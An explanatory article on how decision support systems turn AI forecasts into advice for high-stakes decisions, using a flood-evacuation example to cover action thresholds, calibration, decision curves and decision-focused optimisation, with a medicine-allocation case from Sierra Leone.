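# Decision support systems that turn AI predictions into advice for people, and how much they improve high-stakes decisions

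## What a decision support system adds to an AI prediction

A decision support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, child protection agencies to rank reports of abuse, and armed forces to find and choose targets. In newer systems, an AI model makes a prediction, which is an estimate of something nobody yet knows, and the rest of the software turns it into something a person can act on.

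Suppose a calibrated model puts the chance that a river will flood a town tonight at 20%, meaning that about one in five nights with that forecast brings a flood. To decide whether to order an evacuation now, the mayor needs more than the forecast. The mayor needs a list of possible actions, including smaller measures such as closing an underpass or moving the residents of one care home, and some idea of the consequences of each, both if the flood comes and if it doesn't. An evacuation on a dry night, for example, costs money and makes residents less likely to follow the next order. The plan must also fit the number of buses and shelter beds the town has, and someone must have the authority to give the order and know that they have it. Once the mayor has put numbers on the consequences, the mayor can compute an action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss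 than not acting. A 20% chance of flooding may be well above the threshold for moving the care home's residents but well below the threshold for evacuating the whole town.

In a practice called anticipatory action, humanitarian agencies decide how they will respond to a forecast before it arrives. OCHA's *Acting Ahead of Floods* (2025), guidance from the UN's humanitarian office, advises agencies to agree on the activities and the trigger in advance and to arrange the money so that it moves quickly. The trigger might be a wind speed in a storm forecast or a volume of water upstream of a flood-prone area, according to PreventionWeb. When the forecast reaches it, funds go out for cash, supplies or evacuations. People still make the decision, but they make it earlier, when they choose the trigger. Some triggers already use AI. According to Diaz and Royz, the International Rescue Committee used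 Google's flood forecasts in the trigger that released cash to 3,000 households in Adamawa State, Nigeria. Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026) reports 146 activations in 54 countries that year, across all hazards and with or without AI.

### From data to outcome

A decision support system is one part of a process that goes from data to prediction to advice to human decision to outcome. Any step can fail even when all the earlier steps worked.

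Data may be missing. Diaz and Royz note that northern Kenya had no flood forecast data until AI models provided dozens of reporting points there. Data may also come from the wrong period. For example, a model that learned from mild decades was trained on few extreme floods.

An accurate prediction can still leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. The Star's *Analysis-AI enhances flood warnings but cannot erase risk of disaster* (2024) reported that AI-enhanced forecasting systems accurately predicted the rain before the floods that hit parts of Europe in September 2024, but that forecasts of its effects on the ground were poor. An emergency planner needs to know how deep the water will be in a particular street, and rainfall is only a rough guide to that. *AIFL* (2026), from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, presents an AI model that predicts how much water a river will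 carry in the coming days. River flow is closer to what the planner needs, but it still doesn't give the depth of water in a street.

Turning a good prediction into advice can make it less useful. If the software shows a red light only when the risk reaches 50%, the mayor never hears about a night when it is 20%. The way advice is presented can also have subtler effects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, warns that framing effects, in which people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are presented, may undermine careful judgement.

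In the Valencia floods of 2024, the failure was in the human decision to warn people. Spain's weather service issued its highest alert for flash floods there at 7.36 on the morning of 29 October. The regional government, which was responsible for alerts to mobile phones, sent one at about 8 in the evening, when many residents were already stuck in their cars and homes, as Context's *Spain floods expose flaws in Europe's early warning systems* reported. Local media quoted the regional interior minister, Salomé Pradas, as saying that she had not known until that afternoon that the phone alert system existed. The floods killed 233 people, according to Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Dos años de la DANA*. In the government's defence, Valencia's fire chief, Jose Miguel Basset, argued that a message to thousands of phones calls for caution, DW reported. A needless mass alert does some harm, but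 someone has to weigh that against the harm of sending no alert, and do so before the water arrives. An AI forecast would have left that decision to the same officials. When another storm approached in October 2026, the regional government sent six phone alerts and convened its emergency coordination centre four times, starting two days before the flooding, according to El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026). The storms differed, which limits the comparison, but the institution and its alert system were the same.

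Even a prompt decision may not produce the intended outcome. Context also reports that, among people who received a warning of the 2021 German floods, 85% did not expect very severe flooding and 46% said they did not know how to protect themselves. A more accurate model would have done little to help these people.

### What the system hands over

Decision support systems differ in how much they do before a person takes over. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort military systems into description, prediction and prescription, and add that many do more than one. The same division works for civilian systems. Prescription can mean a single recommendation or a whole plan, and the table separates these because they are rather different.

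| The system | Output on the night of the flood | What the person still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| describes | A map of current river levels | What will happen, and what to do about it |
| predicts | "20% chance of flooding by midnight" | Which actions are possible and whether 20% justifies any of them |
| recommends one action | "Evacuate the care home" | Whether the recommendation is right, and whether a better option is missing |
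| produces a plan | A timetable of buses, routes and shelters for every district | Whether the goals and limits behind the plan are the right ones |

People have less work left to do further down the table, but that work doesn't get easier. A mayor can check a river level by looking at the river. To check a plan, the mayor would have to know which streets the software treated as passable and how it weighed an hour's delay in one district against a bus in another. Military staffs have the same difficulty checking a course of action, their term for a complete option for carrying out a mission. Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, began at the top of the table, with the analysis of drone video.

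### Decision support before AI

Decision support is much older than machine learning. It grew out of operations research, which models decisions mathematically. An analyst specifies the available choices, the limits on them and the quantity to maximize or minimize, then computes the best choice. British scientists developed the field around the Second World War. In one study, Patrick Blackett's staff found that a convoy's losses depended largely on the number of its escorts and much less on its size, so a few large convoys were easier to defend than many small ones. The field has since spread widely, and *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic review, describes its methods and applications in alphabetical entries.

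Computers let managers use such models themselves. *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, by Power, names SAGE, a North American air defence system completed in 1962, as probably the first computerised decision support system built around data. In 1966 Michael Scott Morton, a doctoral student at Harvard, had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment using a light pen and a screen linked by modem to two Univac computers. In 1971 Gorry and Scott Morton proposed the name "decision support systems" for software that helps with semi-structured and unstructured decisions, which a routine report or formula cannot settle on its own. Steven Alter's study of 56 such systems, published in 1980, found that they ranged from "file drawers", which only gave access to data, to models that suggested a specific decision. Systems made such suggestions only for tasks that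 were already fairly structured or well understood.

In many of these systems the user could see the inputs. Power notes that systems built around a model used limited data and parameters that the decision-makers provided. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the military example of software that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation.

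Machine learning systems base their predictions on statistical patterns extracted from large amounts of data, rather than on rules that someone wrote down. They can therefore predict things for which no formula exists, such as the course of an illness, but the officer can no longer redo the calculation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Decision Support* describes AI systems as black boxes, whose users see the inputs and outputs but not the workings, and says that current techniques for explaining them tend to be untrustworthy.

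Language models let advice take more forms. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes prototypes in which generative AI helps people evaluate the alternatives instead of recommending one. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that makes the decision with support from people, tools and extra information. This is not decision support in the ordinary sense, in which a person decides.

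### Reliance and complementarity

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the system's advice. A flood officer who issues a warning on nine of the ten nights when the system recommends one relies on it heavily. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when the officer evacuates a street because a broken gauge has pushed up the forecast. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the officer ignores a third alarm after two false ones and the river floods. Designers want calibrated reliance, in which people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. The rate of agreement alone can't show whether reliance is calibrated, because the one night the officer rejected the advice may have been the night of the flood.

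Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. An officer who never looks at the rising river because the screen is green shows the second kind, even though the system gave no explicit advice. Over-reliance describes the person's decision, and automation bias is one habit that can lead to it. Nadibaidze and colleagues worry that commanders under time pressure may become "rubber stamps". They are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, when in many instances it appears to weaken it.

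A person and an AI show complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. If the officer alone makes the right call on 80 nights in 100, the model alone on 85, and the officer with the model on 90, the pair shows complementarity. If the pair makes the right call on only 83, the model has helped the officer, but the town would have done better to follow the model alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" for any improvement over the unaided person and "impairment" for cases where assistance makes the person's decisions worse.

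The same paper gives a mathematical account of when each occurs, which depends largely on how much the person and the AI draw on the same information. If the officer and the AI both rely on the same gauge, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but people tend to treat it as independent confirmation, an error the paper calls correlation neglect. When the overlap is high, this error does so much damage in the paper's model that assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. The result is theoretical and concerns idealised decision-makers, but it suggests that even a competent adviser can make a competent person's decisions worse.

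### Why high stakes make it harder

An online shop can test recommendations on its customers and tolerate the bad ones, but a hospital or an army can't, because a single error may kill someone. Missed dangers and false alarms also seldom do equal harm, yet a system that only minimises the number of mistakes gives a missed flood the same weight as a needless evacuation.

Feedback is also rare or late. Suppose the town gets a 20% flood forecast twice a year, or twenty times in ten years. If the true chance is 20%, the town will see between one and seven floods on those nights in about 95% of such decades. If the true chance is 10%, the equivalent range is zero to four. Three floods would be consistent with either, so after a decade the town still can't tell whether its forecast overstates the danger by a factor of two. Acting on a warning may also make it impossible to check. When doctors treat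 a patient whom the system flagged and the patient recovers, nobody learns whether the warning was right.

Dublin is about to pilot an AI system that could warn of major floods 13 to 21 hours ahead (Costa, 2026, *New AI early warning system for major floods to pilot in Dublin*). In Valencia, more than twelve hours passed between the weather service's alert and the message to people's phones. A delay that long would use up nearly all of a 13-hour warning.

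Rodríguez Corchado reports that two years after that flood, the Spanish courts were still investigating why the alert came so late and who was responsible. Anyone who commissions or reviews a decision support system faces similar but more general questions about whether people make better decisions with the system than without it, and who is responsible for those decisions.

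## Setting the costs of error and the threshold for action

To compute an action threshold, the mayor must first assign a loss, a number for how bad the result would be, to each combination of action and outcome. In the simplest version of the flood example, the mayor either evacuates the town or leaves residents in place. Evacuating has a loss of 1 whether or not the town floods, and a flood without an evacuation has a loss of 20. The losses could be in millions of euros or any other unit, because only their ratio affects the choice.

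| | Flood | No flood | Expected loss at a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 20 | 0 | 4 |

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by its probability. At a 20% chance of flooding, staying has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0 = 4 and evacuating has an expected loss of 1, so the mayor should evacuate the town, even though it will probably stay dry.

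### The action threshold

With only two actions, the mayor can skip the table and compare the forecast with a single number. Each error has a cost relative to the right action for that night. A false alarm costs 1, since staying would have cost nothing. A miss costs 19, since even the right action, evacuating, would have cost 1. If p is the probability of a flood, evacuating is better when p × 19 is greater than (1 − p) × 1. Rearranging gives the action threshold:

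threshold = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost) = 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for medical treatment. Weather forecasters call it the cost-loss model and write it more briefly as the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it averts, here 1/20. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane.

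The threshold rises with the cost of the precaution. If evacuating cost 8, the threshold would be 40%, and a 20% forecast would not justify the order. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. Evacuation protects people but not their houses, so a flood might still do 4 worth of damage to an evacuated town. A miss would then cost only 15 more than evacuating before the flood, and the threshold would rise to 1/16, or about 6%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk above 10% should take it. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%.

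A red light that comes on only when the probability reaches 50% has a threshold built in. On the night when the probability is 20%, a mayor who waits for the light incurs an expected loss of 4 instead of 1. A 50% threshold is right only when a false alarm and a miss do equal harm, yet such thresholds are common. *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI* (2026) uses the cost-loss model to value its flood maps, but first applies a 50% threshold to mark each point as flooded or dry. A street with a 40% chance of flooding therefore counts as dry for every user, however cheap the precaution. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from major machine learning conferences and found that most of them evaluated models at a fixed threshold or on the top-ranked cases.

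Palmer and Richardson measured how much value users lose when a forecast gives no probability. They compared ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast of European rainfall in summer 2014 with its ensemble, a set of model runs whose spread gives a probability. The ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio. For users with very low or very high ratios, the single forecast was worth no more than knowing how often it usually rains.

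Adding an option can change which action is best. Suppose the mayor could also move only the care home, which costs 0.2 and halves the loss from a flood to 10. Staying is now best below 2%, moving the care home between 2% and 8%, and evacuating everyone above 8%. A mayor who overlooked this option would evacuate the whole town at 6%, even though moving only the care home has a lower expected loss. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) also uses several thresholds, in a warning service for a fictitious river town. A moderate flood warrants a warning at a probability of 50%, a severe one at 25% and an extreme one at 20%. When the choices interact, as when every district needs the same buses, the mayor needs a single plan that covers them all, which a set of thresholds can't provide.

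### Why calibration matters

At a forecast of 4%, staying has an expected loss of 0.8, so the mayor is right to stay. But if floods come on 10% of the nights with that forecast, the expected loss of staying is 2, and staying is wrong. An error of the same six percentage points may do no harm further from the threshold. If the forecast is 20% and the true figure is 26%, the mayor evacuates either way.

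Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain that someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on can do no better than to treat it as the true probability, even if a better-informed forecaster would give different numbers. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes a second guarantee of calibration, called "no surprises", which means that the user's average loss equals the average loss the forecasts led them to expect.

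Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If the river floods on 3% of nights, a forecast of 3% every night is perfectly calibrated, but the town never evacuates. A useful forecast must also give higher probabilities to dangerous nights than to safe ones, which statisticians call discrimination.

A model with good discrimination, meaning that it ranks patients well by risk, can still select too many of them for treatment if it overestimates that risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of the ten-year risk of heart disease, which an earlier study had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, but it overestimated their risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Many of the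 additional men would take a drug even though their actual risk was below the threshold.

### Checking calibration

To check calibration, analysts group past cases with similar forecasts and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the event happened. On a plot of one against the other, a calibrated model follows the diagonal. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues distinguish four levels of strictness:

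- Mean calibration: the average forecast matches the overall rate of events.
- Weak calibration: the forecasts are also neither too extreme nor too timid on average.
- Moderate calibration: the rate of events matches the forecast at every forecast value.
- Strong calibration: the forecasts are right for every combination of inputs, which the paper calls utopian.

The threshold rule requires the moderate level of calibration. To plot calibration precisely, the paper suggests using at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without. A town that floods once a year would need 200 years of records to reach that number of floods, so its forecaster has to pool records from many rivers. A model calibrated on the pooled records may still give the wrong probabilities for the town.

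Analysts often summarise the plot in one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between forecast and frequency. The result depends on how they group the cases. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show why some grouping is unavoidable. If every forecast is a slightly different number, each can be compared with only one outcome, which either happened or didn't, so even a perfect forecaster looks bad. They propose rounding the forecasts and acting on the rounded values. They prove that the resulting measure limits how much a user can lose by trusting the forecasts, and that analysts can estimate it from a modest sample.

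A buyer can also test a forecast on the decision it will be used for. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, compared the costs that forecasts led users to expect with the costs that followed, for an AI weather model and ECMWF's physics-based one. The two models did about equally well on standard scores for temperature forecasts. For farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, the AI model did better for plants that could survive quite low temperatures, but its lead shrank or reversed for more delicate plants, so the better model may depend on the crop.

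A model that passes these checks on average can still fail for a subgroup. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, constructs an example with 50 men, 50 women and a treatment threshold of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for 50 people and 20% for the other 50, and both predictions match the share of each group that has the event. But the 10 men in the high-risk group have a true risk of only 40%, and the 10 women in the low-risk group have a true risk of 60%. Doctors who follow the model therefore treat men whose risk is below the threshold and leave women whose risk is above it untreated. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many subgroups, but it can protect only the groups that someone has thought to include and has enough data to check.

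Calibration also worsens when conditions change. A new embankment would make a town's old flood probabilities too high. In medicine, a model developed at a hospital where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk at hospitals where it is rare. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores for heart surgery, notes that the maintainers of one established set of scores periodically re-estimate them, but that studies of machine learning models in medicine often omit calibration.

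A hospital that chose its threshold to suit inflated probabilities must choose a new one when it corrects them. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, examined software that New York's Mount Sinai hospitals were using to decide which patients a dietitian should see. It ranked patients fairly well but overestimated their risk, more so for women than for men. Recalibration largely corrected the probabilities, but the share of malnourished patients whom the software flagged fell from 75% to 35%. Liou and colleagues expect that a lower threshold would catch some of the patients missed after recalibration.

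### Whether to wait for another report

The mayor can often wait for a better forecast, but even an accurate one is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. The most that any forecast could be worth is the value of perfect information, which is how much the expected loss would fall if the mayor knew for certain what the river would do. At a 4% chance of flooding, the best choice without more information is to stay, with an expected loss of 0.8. A mayor who knew the truth would evacuate only on the 4% of nights when a flood was coming, for an expected loss of 0.04, so perfect information is worth 0.76. It is worth the most, 0.95, at the 5% threshold, where staying and evacuating have the same expected loss.

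Waiting for more information can increase losses, and the information may be wrong. Suppose a reading from an upstream gauge will be available in three hours. The gauge reads high before 90% of floods and before 10% of dry nights. By then some roads will be under water, so evacuating will carry a loss of 3 instead of 1. If the chance of a flood is 4%, waiting and then following the gauge has an expected loss of about 0.48, compared with 0.8 for staying, so the mayor should wait. If the chance is 20%, waiting has an expected loss of about 1.18, compared with 1 for evacuating at once, so the mayor should give the order now.

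Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, applied this reasoning to hurricane preparations in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Allowing for better forecasts to come cut expected costs by up to 8%, compared with making each decision as if none were coming. Towns can also benefit from needing less notice to evacuate. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, found that in some regions where evacuations need two to three days' notice, every six hours saved can cut the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Speeding up evacuation with extra buses may therefore improve the decision as much as a better model would.

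### Comparing systems across thresholds

Someone choosing between two warning systems has to weigh the floods each one catches against its false alarms. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 and which is now common in medicine, does this with a quantity called net benefit. For n cases and a threshold t:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

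The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as floods caught. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so nineteen needless evacuations cancel out the benefit of catching one flood in time. The following example uses 1,000 nights with 30 floods and two hypothetical systems that output only yes or no. Net benefit is per 1,000 nights.

| Policy | Floods caught | False alarms | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
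|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never evacuate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always evacuate | 30 | 970 | −21.1 | −212.5 |
| System A | 28 | 80 | 23.8 | 8.0 |
| System B | 21 | 10 | 20.5 | 18.5 |

For a town with a 5% threshold, System A is better than System B, even though A is wrong on 82 nights and B on only 19. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose B. At that threshold, A's score equals that of catching 23.8 floods with no false alarms. Above a threshold of about 9%, B is better. If a system outputs probabilities, the analyst recounts its hits and false alarms at each threshold and plots the result as a curve.

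Vickers and colleagues advise users to agree on a range of reasonable thresholds first, then check whether one system is best throughout it. They warn against using the curve to pick the best threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, apply this approach to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%. Across that whole range, using the model had a higher net benefit than giving everyone or no one advanced surgery, although the model underestimated risk. At the 10% threshold, the net benefit was only slightly higher with the model (0.44) than with advanced surgery for everyone (0.43).

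Hoessly explains that a model does better than acting on no one if the event rate among the cases it flags is above the threshold for action, and better than acting on everyone if the event rate among the other cases is below that threshold.

Net benefit also counts every case caught as equally valuable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, construct an example in which two groups of patients have the same threshold, but one group gains more from treatment and the model misses more patients in that group. Net benefit is higher with the model, but the patients' total quality of life is slightly higher if doctors treat everyone. An evaluator who suspects such differences should compute a separate decision curve for each group.

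### Who should set the losses

The data can't determine how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) describes how much the choice of when to warn or close a bridge depends on this comparison. Users who assign a high cost to collapse get earlier warnings and more false alarms, while those who assign a high cost to traffic disruption get fewer closures. The paper therefore presents its threshold as valid only for the costs it assumed. Often nobody has specified the costs at all. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather decisions with costs already assigned, found none, and had to invent their own.

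If the users don't set the losses, the developer sets them by choosing a cut-off, usually without knowing the town or the patient. The people who will bear the consequences have a better claim to set them. In medicine, that is largely the patient. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with young children who wants a biopsy at a low risk of cancer, and an older man who would accept one only at a higher risk. A mayor can't set a separate threshold for each resident, because one order covers the whole town. An elected authority should therefore set the losses in public before the storm, after hearing from people such as the care home's manager and the residents who would have to move.

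Experts can supply many of the facts. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* reports that a study of hurricane forecasts at US military bases put the average economic cost of an injury at $133,066. The study also counted evacuations and lost public trust, which earlier estimates had tended to omit. Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* extends the cost-loss model to include this loss of trust. If lost trust added 0.5 to the harm of each false alarm, the town's threshold would rise from 5% to about 7%. This correction is rough, because the damage to trust depends on how often the town sounds the alarm.

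Estimates of the losses seldom have to be exact. If the forecast gives a 20% chance of flooding, the mayor should evacuate if an unprepared flood is more than five times as bad as an evacuation. Councillors who disagree about whether it is 15 or 40 times as bad can still agree to evacuate. Their disagreement matters only when the forecast falls between their thresholds, which are about 7% and 2.5%.

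### Harms that resist a common scale

Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss, but their method requires a number for it, and some officials will refuse to put deaths and euros on one scale. Multi-criteria methods keep the harms separate for as long as possible. The analyst first removes any option that is worse than another on one harm and better on none. The decision-makers then say how much of one harm they would accept to avoid some of another, and the analyst checks whether the same option is still best under other plausible weights. Suppose an evacuation would cost €2 million and reduce the expected number of deaths by 0.5. The choice then depends on whether preventing a death is worth €4 million, which a mayor may be able to judge even if they can't put an exact value on a life.

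Another approach is a hard constraint, such as a limit on the share of disasters that the authorities may miss. The trade-off remains, because missing fewer disasters means raising more false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* calculates the false alarm rate for Atlantic hurricanes. If officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. Anyone who proposes a limit on one kind of error should calculate the resulting rate of the other before adopting it.

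Under a worst-case rule, the mayor ignores probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest possible loss is 1 from evacuating and 20 from staying, so the town would evacuate every night. Such a rule makes more sense when nobody can give a single credible probability. If experts agree only that the chance of a flood is between 2% and 10%, the mayor can compare the expected losses at 10%, the worst case. Staying then has an expected loss of 2 and evacuating has a loss of 1, so a cautious mayor would evacuate.

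Calculating a threshold from a table of losses can hide value judgements, especially if the table stays in a contractor's files. A threshold of 5% looks like a technical result, but it rests on someone's opinion that a flood is 20 times as bad as an evacuation, and any harm that nobody thought to list counts as zero. Leaving the losses unstated hides the judgement further, whereas publishing the figure of 20 lets residents dispute it. A cut-off of 50% implies that an unprepared flood is only twice as bad as an evacuation, which few residents would accept if asked. Some analysts instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, a statistic that adds up a model's success rates on cases with and without the event. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that this implicitly sets the threshold at the overall rate of the event. For a river that floods on 3% of nights, the threshold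 would be 3% whether an evacuation meant a short walk uphill or a week in a sports hall.

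## Choosing a plan when resources are limited

Suppose a forecast puts a school, a care home and a campsite all above their action thresholds for evacuation, but the town has only four buses, and each has time for one trip. Evacuating the school takes three buses and reduces the expected loss by 10. The care home and the campsite take two buses each, and evacuating either one reduces the expected loss by 6. A mayor who starts with the most valuable evacuation sends three buses to the school and has one left, which isn't enough to evacuate either of the other sites. Evacuating the care home and the campsite instead uses all four buses and reduces the expected loss by 12.

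This is a small optimisation problem of the kind studied in operations research. The decision variables are whether to evacuate each site, the constraint is the four buses, and the objective is to avert as much expected loss as possible. Three yes-or-no choices give eight possible plans, which the mayor can compare by hand. Thirty choices give more than a billion, so planners use software called a solver, which can rule out large groups of plans without examining each one. The solver applies only the constraints that someone has entered, so if nobody has recorded that a lane is too narrow for a bus, the plan may send one down it.

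### Predict, then optimise

Planners seldom know all the numbers in such a problem. The standard approach is predict-then-optimise, which Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, breaks into steps:

1. A model takes what the planner can observe, such as rainfall and river levels, and predicts the unknown numbers, such as the benefit of sending a crew to each site.
2. A solver treats the predictions as true and finds the best plan that satisfies the constraints.
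3. People carry out the plan, and its quality depends on the true numbers.

Engineers usually train the model to minimise squared error, without considering how its forecasts will affect the plan. As a result, a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse plan. In the following example, a repair crew can go to only one of two sites.

| | Site A | Site B | Squared error | Crew goes to | Benefit lost |
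|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True benefit | 10 | 9 | | | |
| High forecast | 14 | 12 | 25 | A | 0 |
| Close forecast | 9 | 9.5 | 1.25 | B | 1 |

The high forecast is badly wrong about both sites but ranks them correctly. The squared error of the close forecast is a twentieth as large, yet a crew that follows it goes to the wrong site. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) illustrates the same problem with someone who must pick the cheaper of two objects before knowing the prices.

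Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, which Liu summarises in a number from 0 to 8. A planner who predicts that cost with the straight line that best fits the past data would switch routes when the number is 4, but should switch at about 1. A line that fits the data much worse but puts the switch there gives nearly optimal decisions. Liu concludes that a planner with a limited budget for data should collect it mainly where the number is around 1 and the routes cost about the same, rather than above 4, where the choice is already clear.

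But Liu shows that the harm from a bad plan can't exceed a fixed multiple of the prediction error, so a sufficiently accurate forecast always leads to a good plan. In the two-site example, any forecast that is off by less than 0.5 at each site sends the crew to A.

### Training a forecast for the decision

Decision-focused learning trains the model on the quality of the plan instead of the accuracy of the forecast. The usual measure is regret, the true cost of the chosen plan minus the true cost of the best plan. If c stands for the true costs, ĉ for the predicted ones and w(·) for the plan that the solver finds from a set of costs:

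regret = c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

When the numbers are benefits, the subtraction is reversed, so the close forecast has a regret of 10 − 9 = 1 and the high forecast has a regret of 0.

Regret is hard to train on directly. Machine learning usually adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction reduces the loss, but a small improvement in a forecast can leave regret unchanged. For example, lowering the close forecast for site B from 9.5 to 9.4 leaves the crew at B and the regret at 1, so the training method has no signal that the change is in the right direction. Researchers therefore train on substitutes that approximate regret but change smoothly. Training is also slow because many methods solve the planning problem repeatedly. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) tries to reduce this computation.

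The resulting forecasts may also be hard to use for anything else. Doubling both numbers in the high forecast, to 28 and 24, would not change the plan, so training on regret does not correct errors of scale. *DFF* (2025) warns that predictions trained this way can lose their physical meaning, and proposes fine-tuning an existing forecasting model instead of training a new one for the decision alone. A town that also compares its forecast with an action threshold still needs calibrated probabilities, which a model trained only on regret can't be relied on to provide.

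The value of decision-focused learning depends largely on whether the model can represent the true relationship. A straight line fitted to a curve will be wrong somewhere, and training on regret moves the errors to places where they don't change the plan. If the model can represent the true relationship, ordinary training tends to learn faster because it uses information in the data that training on regret ignores. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (Tan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical results showing that ordinary training has lower regret when the model is well specified and there is enough data, but that decision-focused training can do better when the model is misspecified. Buyers rarely know which situation they are in, so it makes sense to compare the regret of both methods on past cases that were not used to train either model.

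### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

*Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach in Sierra Leone's national health programme, which gives free medicines to pregnant women and children under five but delivers them to clinics only once a quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of clinics' requests went unfilled. Some clinics ran out while others had more than they could use.

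The researchers had at most 37 months of records for each product at each clinic, and many entries were missing or unreliable. Their model pools data across clinics and, where records are poor, shifts the forecast towards an estimate based on the local population. Its training gives more weight to clinics that are likely to run short, because an error about a well-stocked clinic seldom changes who goes without a product. A solver then divides the national stock among the clinics to minimise expected unmet demand.

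In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, chosen at random. Using a weighted comparison with the other districts, the researchers estimated that the system increased consumption of the allocated products there by 19%. The server cost $30 a month. The government extended the system to the whole country in the third quarter.

Nobody records the patients who leave a clinic without medicine, so Chung and colleagues measured consumption, which Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming Health Care Logistics with Low Cost AI* describes as a proxy for access. The measure is reasonable as long as clinics don't give patients medicines they don't need. How much of the 19% came from decision-focused learning is less clear. The old process allocated stock to districts, which divided it among their clinics, while the new system proposed an amount for each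 clinic directly. That change alone might have helped. In tests on past data, however, the researchers' method did better than existing approaches.

Minimising total unmet demand also doesn't account for how a shortage is spread across clinics. One clinic short of 100 packs counts the same as 100 clinics short of one pack each. A government that cares about the difference has to add it to the optimisation problem, for example by requiring that every clinic gets a minimum share of what it needs.

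### Planning for forecast errors

A solver that treats forecasts as true tends to choose options whose value the model has overestimated. Suppose a crew would do 10 units of good at any of ten sites, and the forecasts are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 13. The solver sends the crew to that site, and the planner expects about 13 units of good but gets 10. With 100 sites, the highest forecast averages about 15. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It makes the solver favour sites with poor data, because noisier forecasts are more likely to be extremely high. Planners can reduce the problem by pulling each noisy forecast towards the average for similar sites before running the solver. The population estimates in Sierra Leone work in a similar way, although Chung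 and colleagues added them to keep clinics with poor records from getting worse forecasts.

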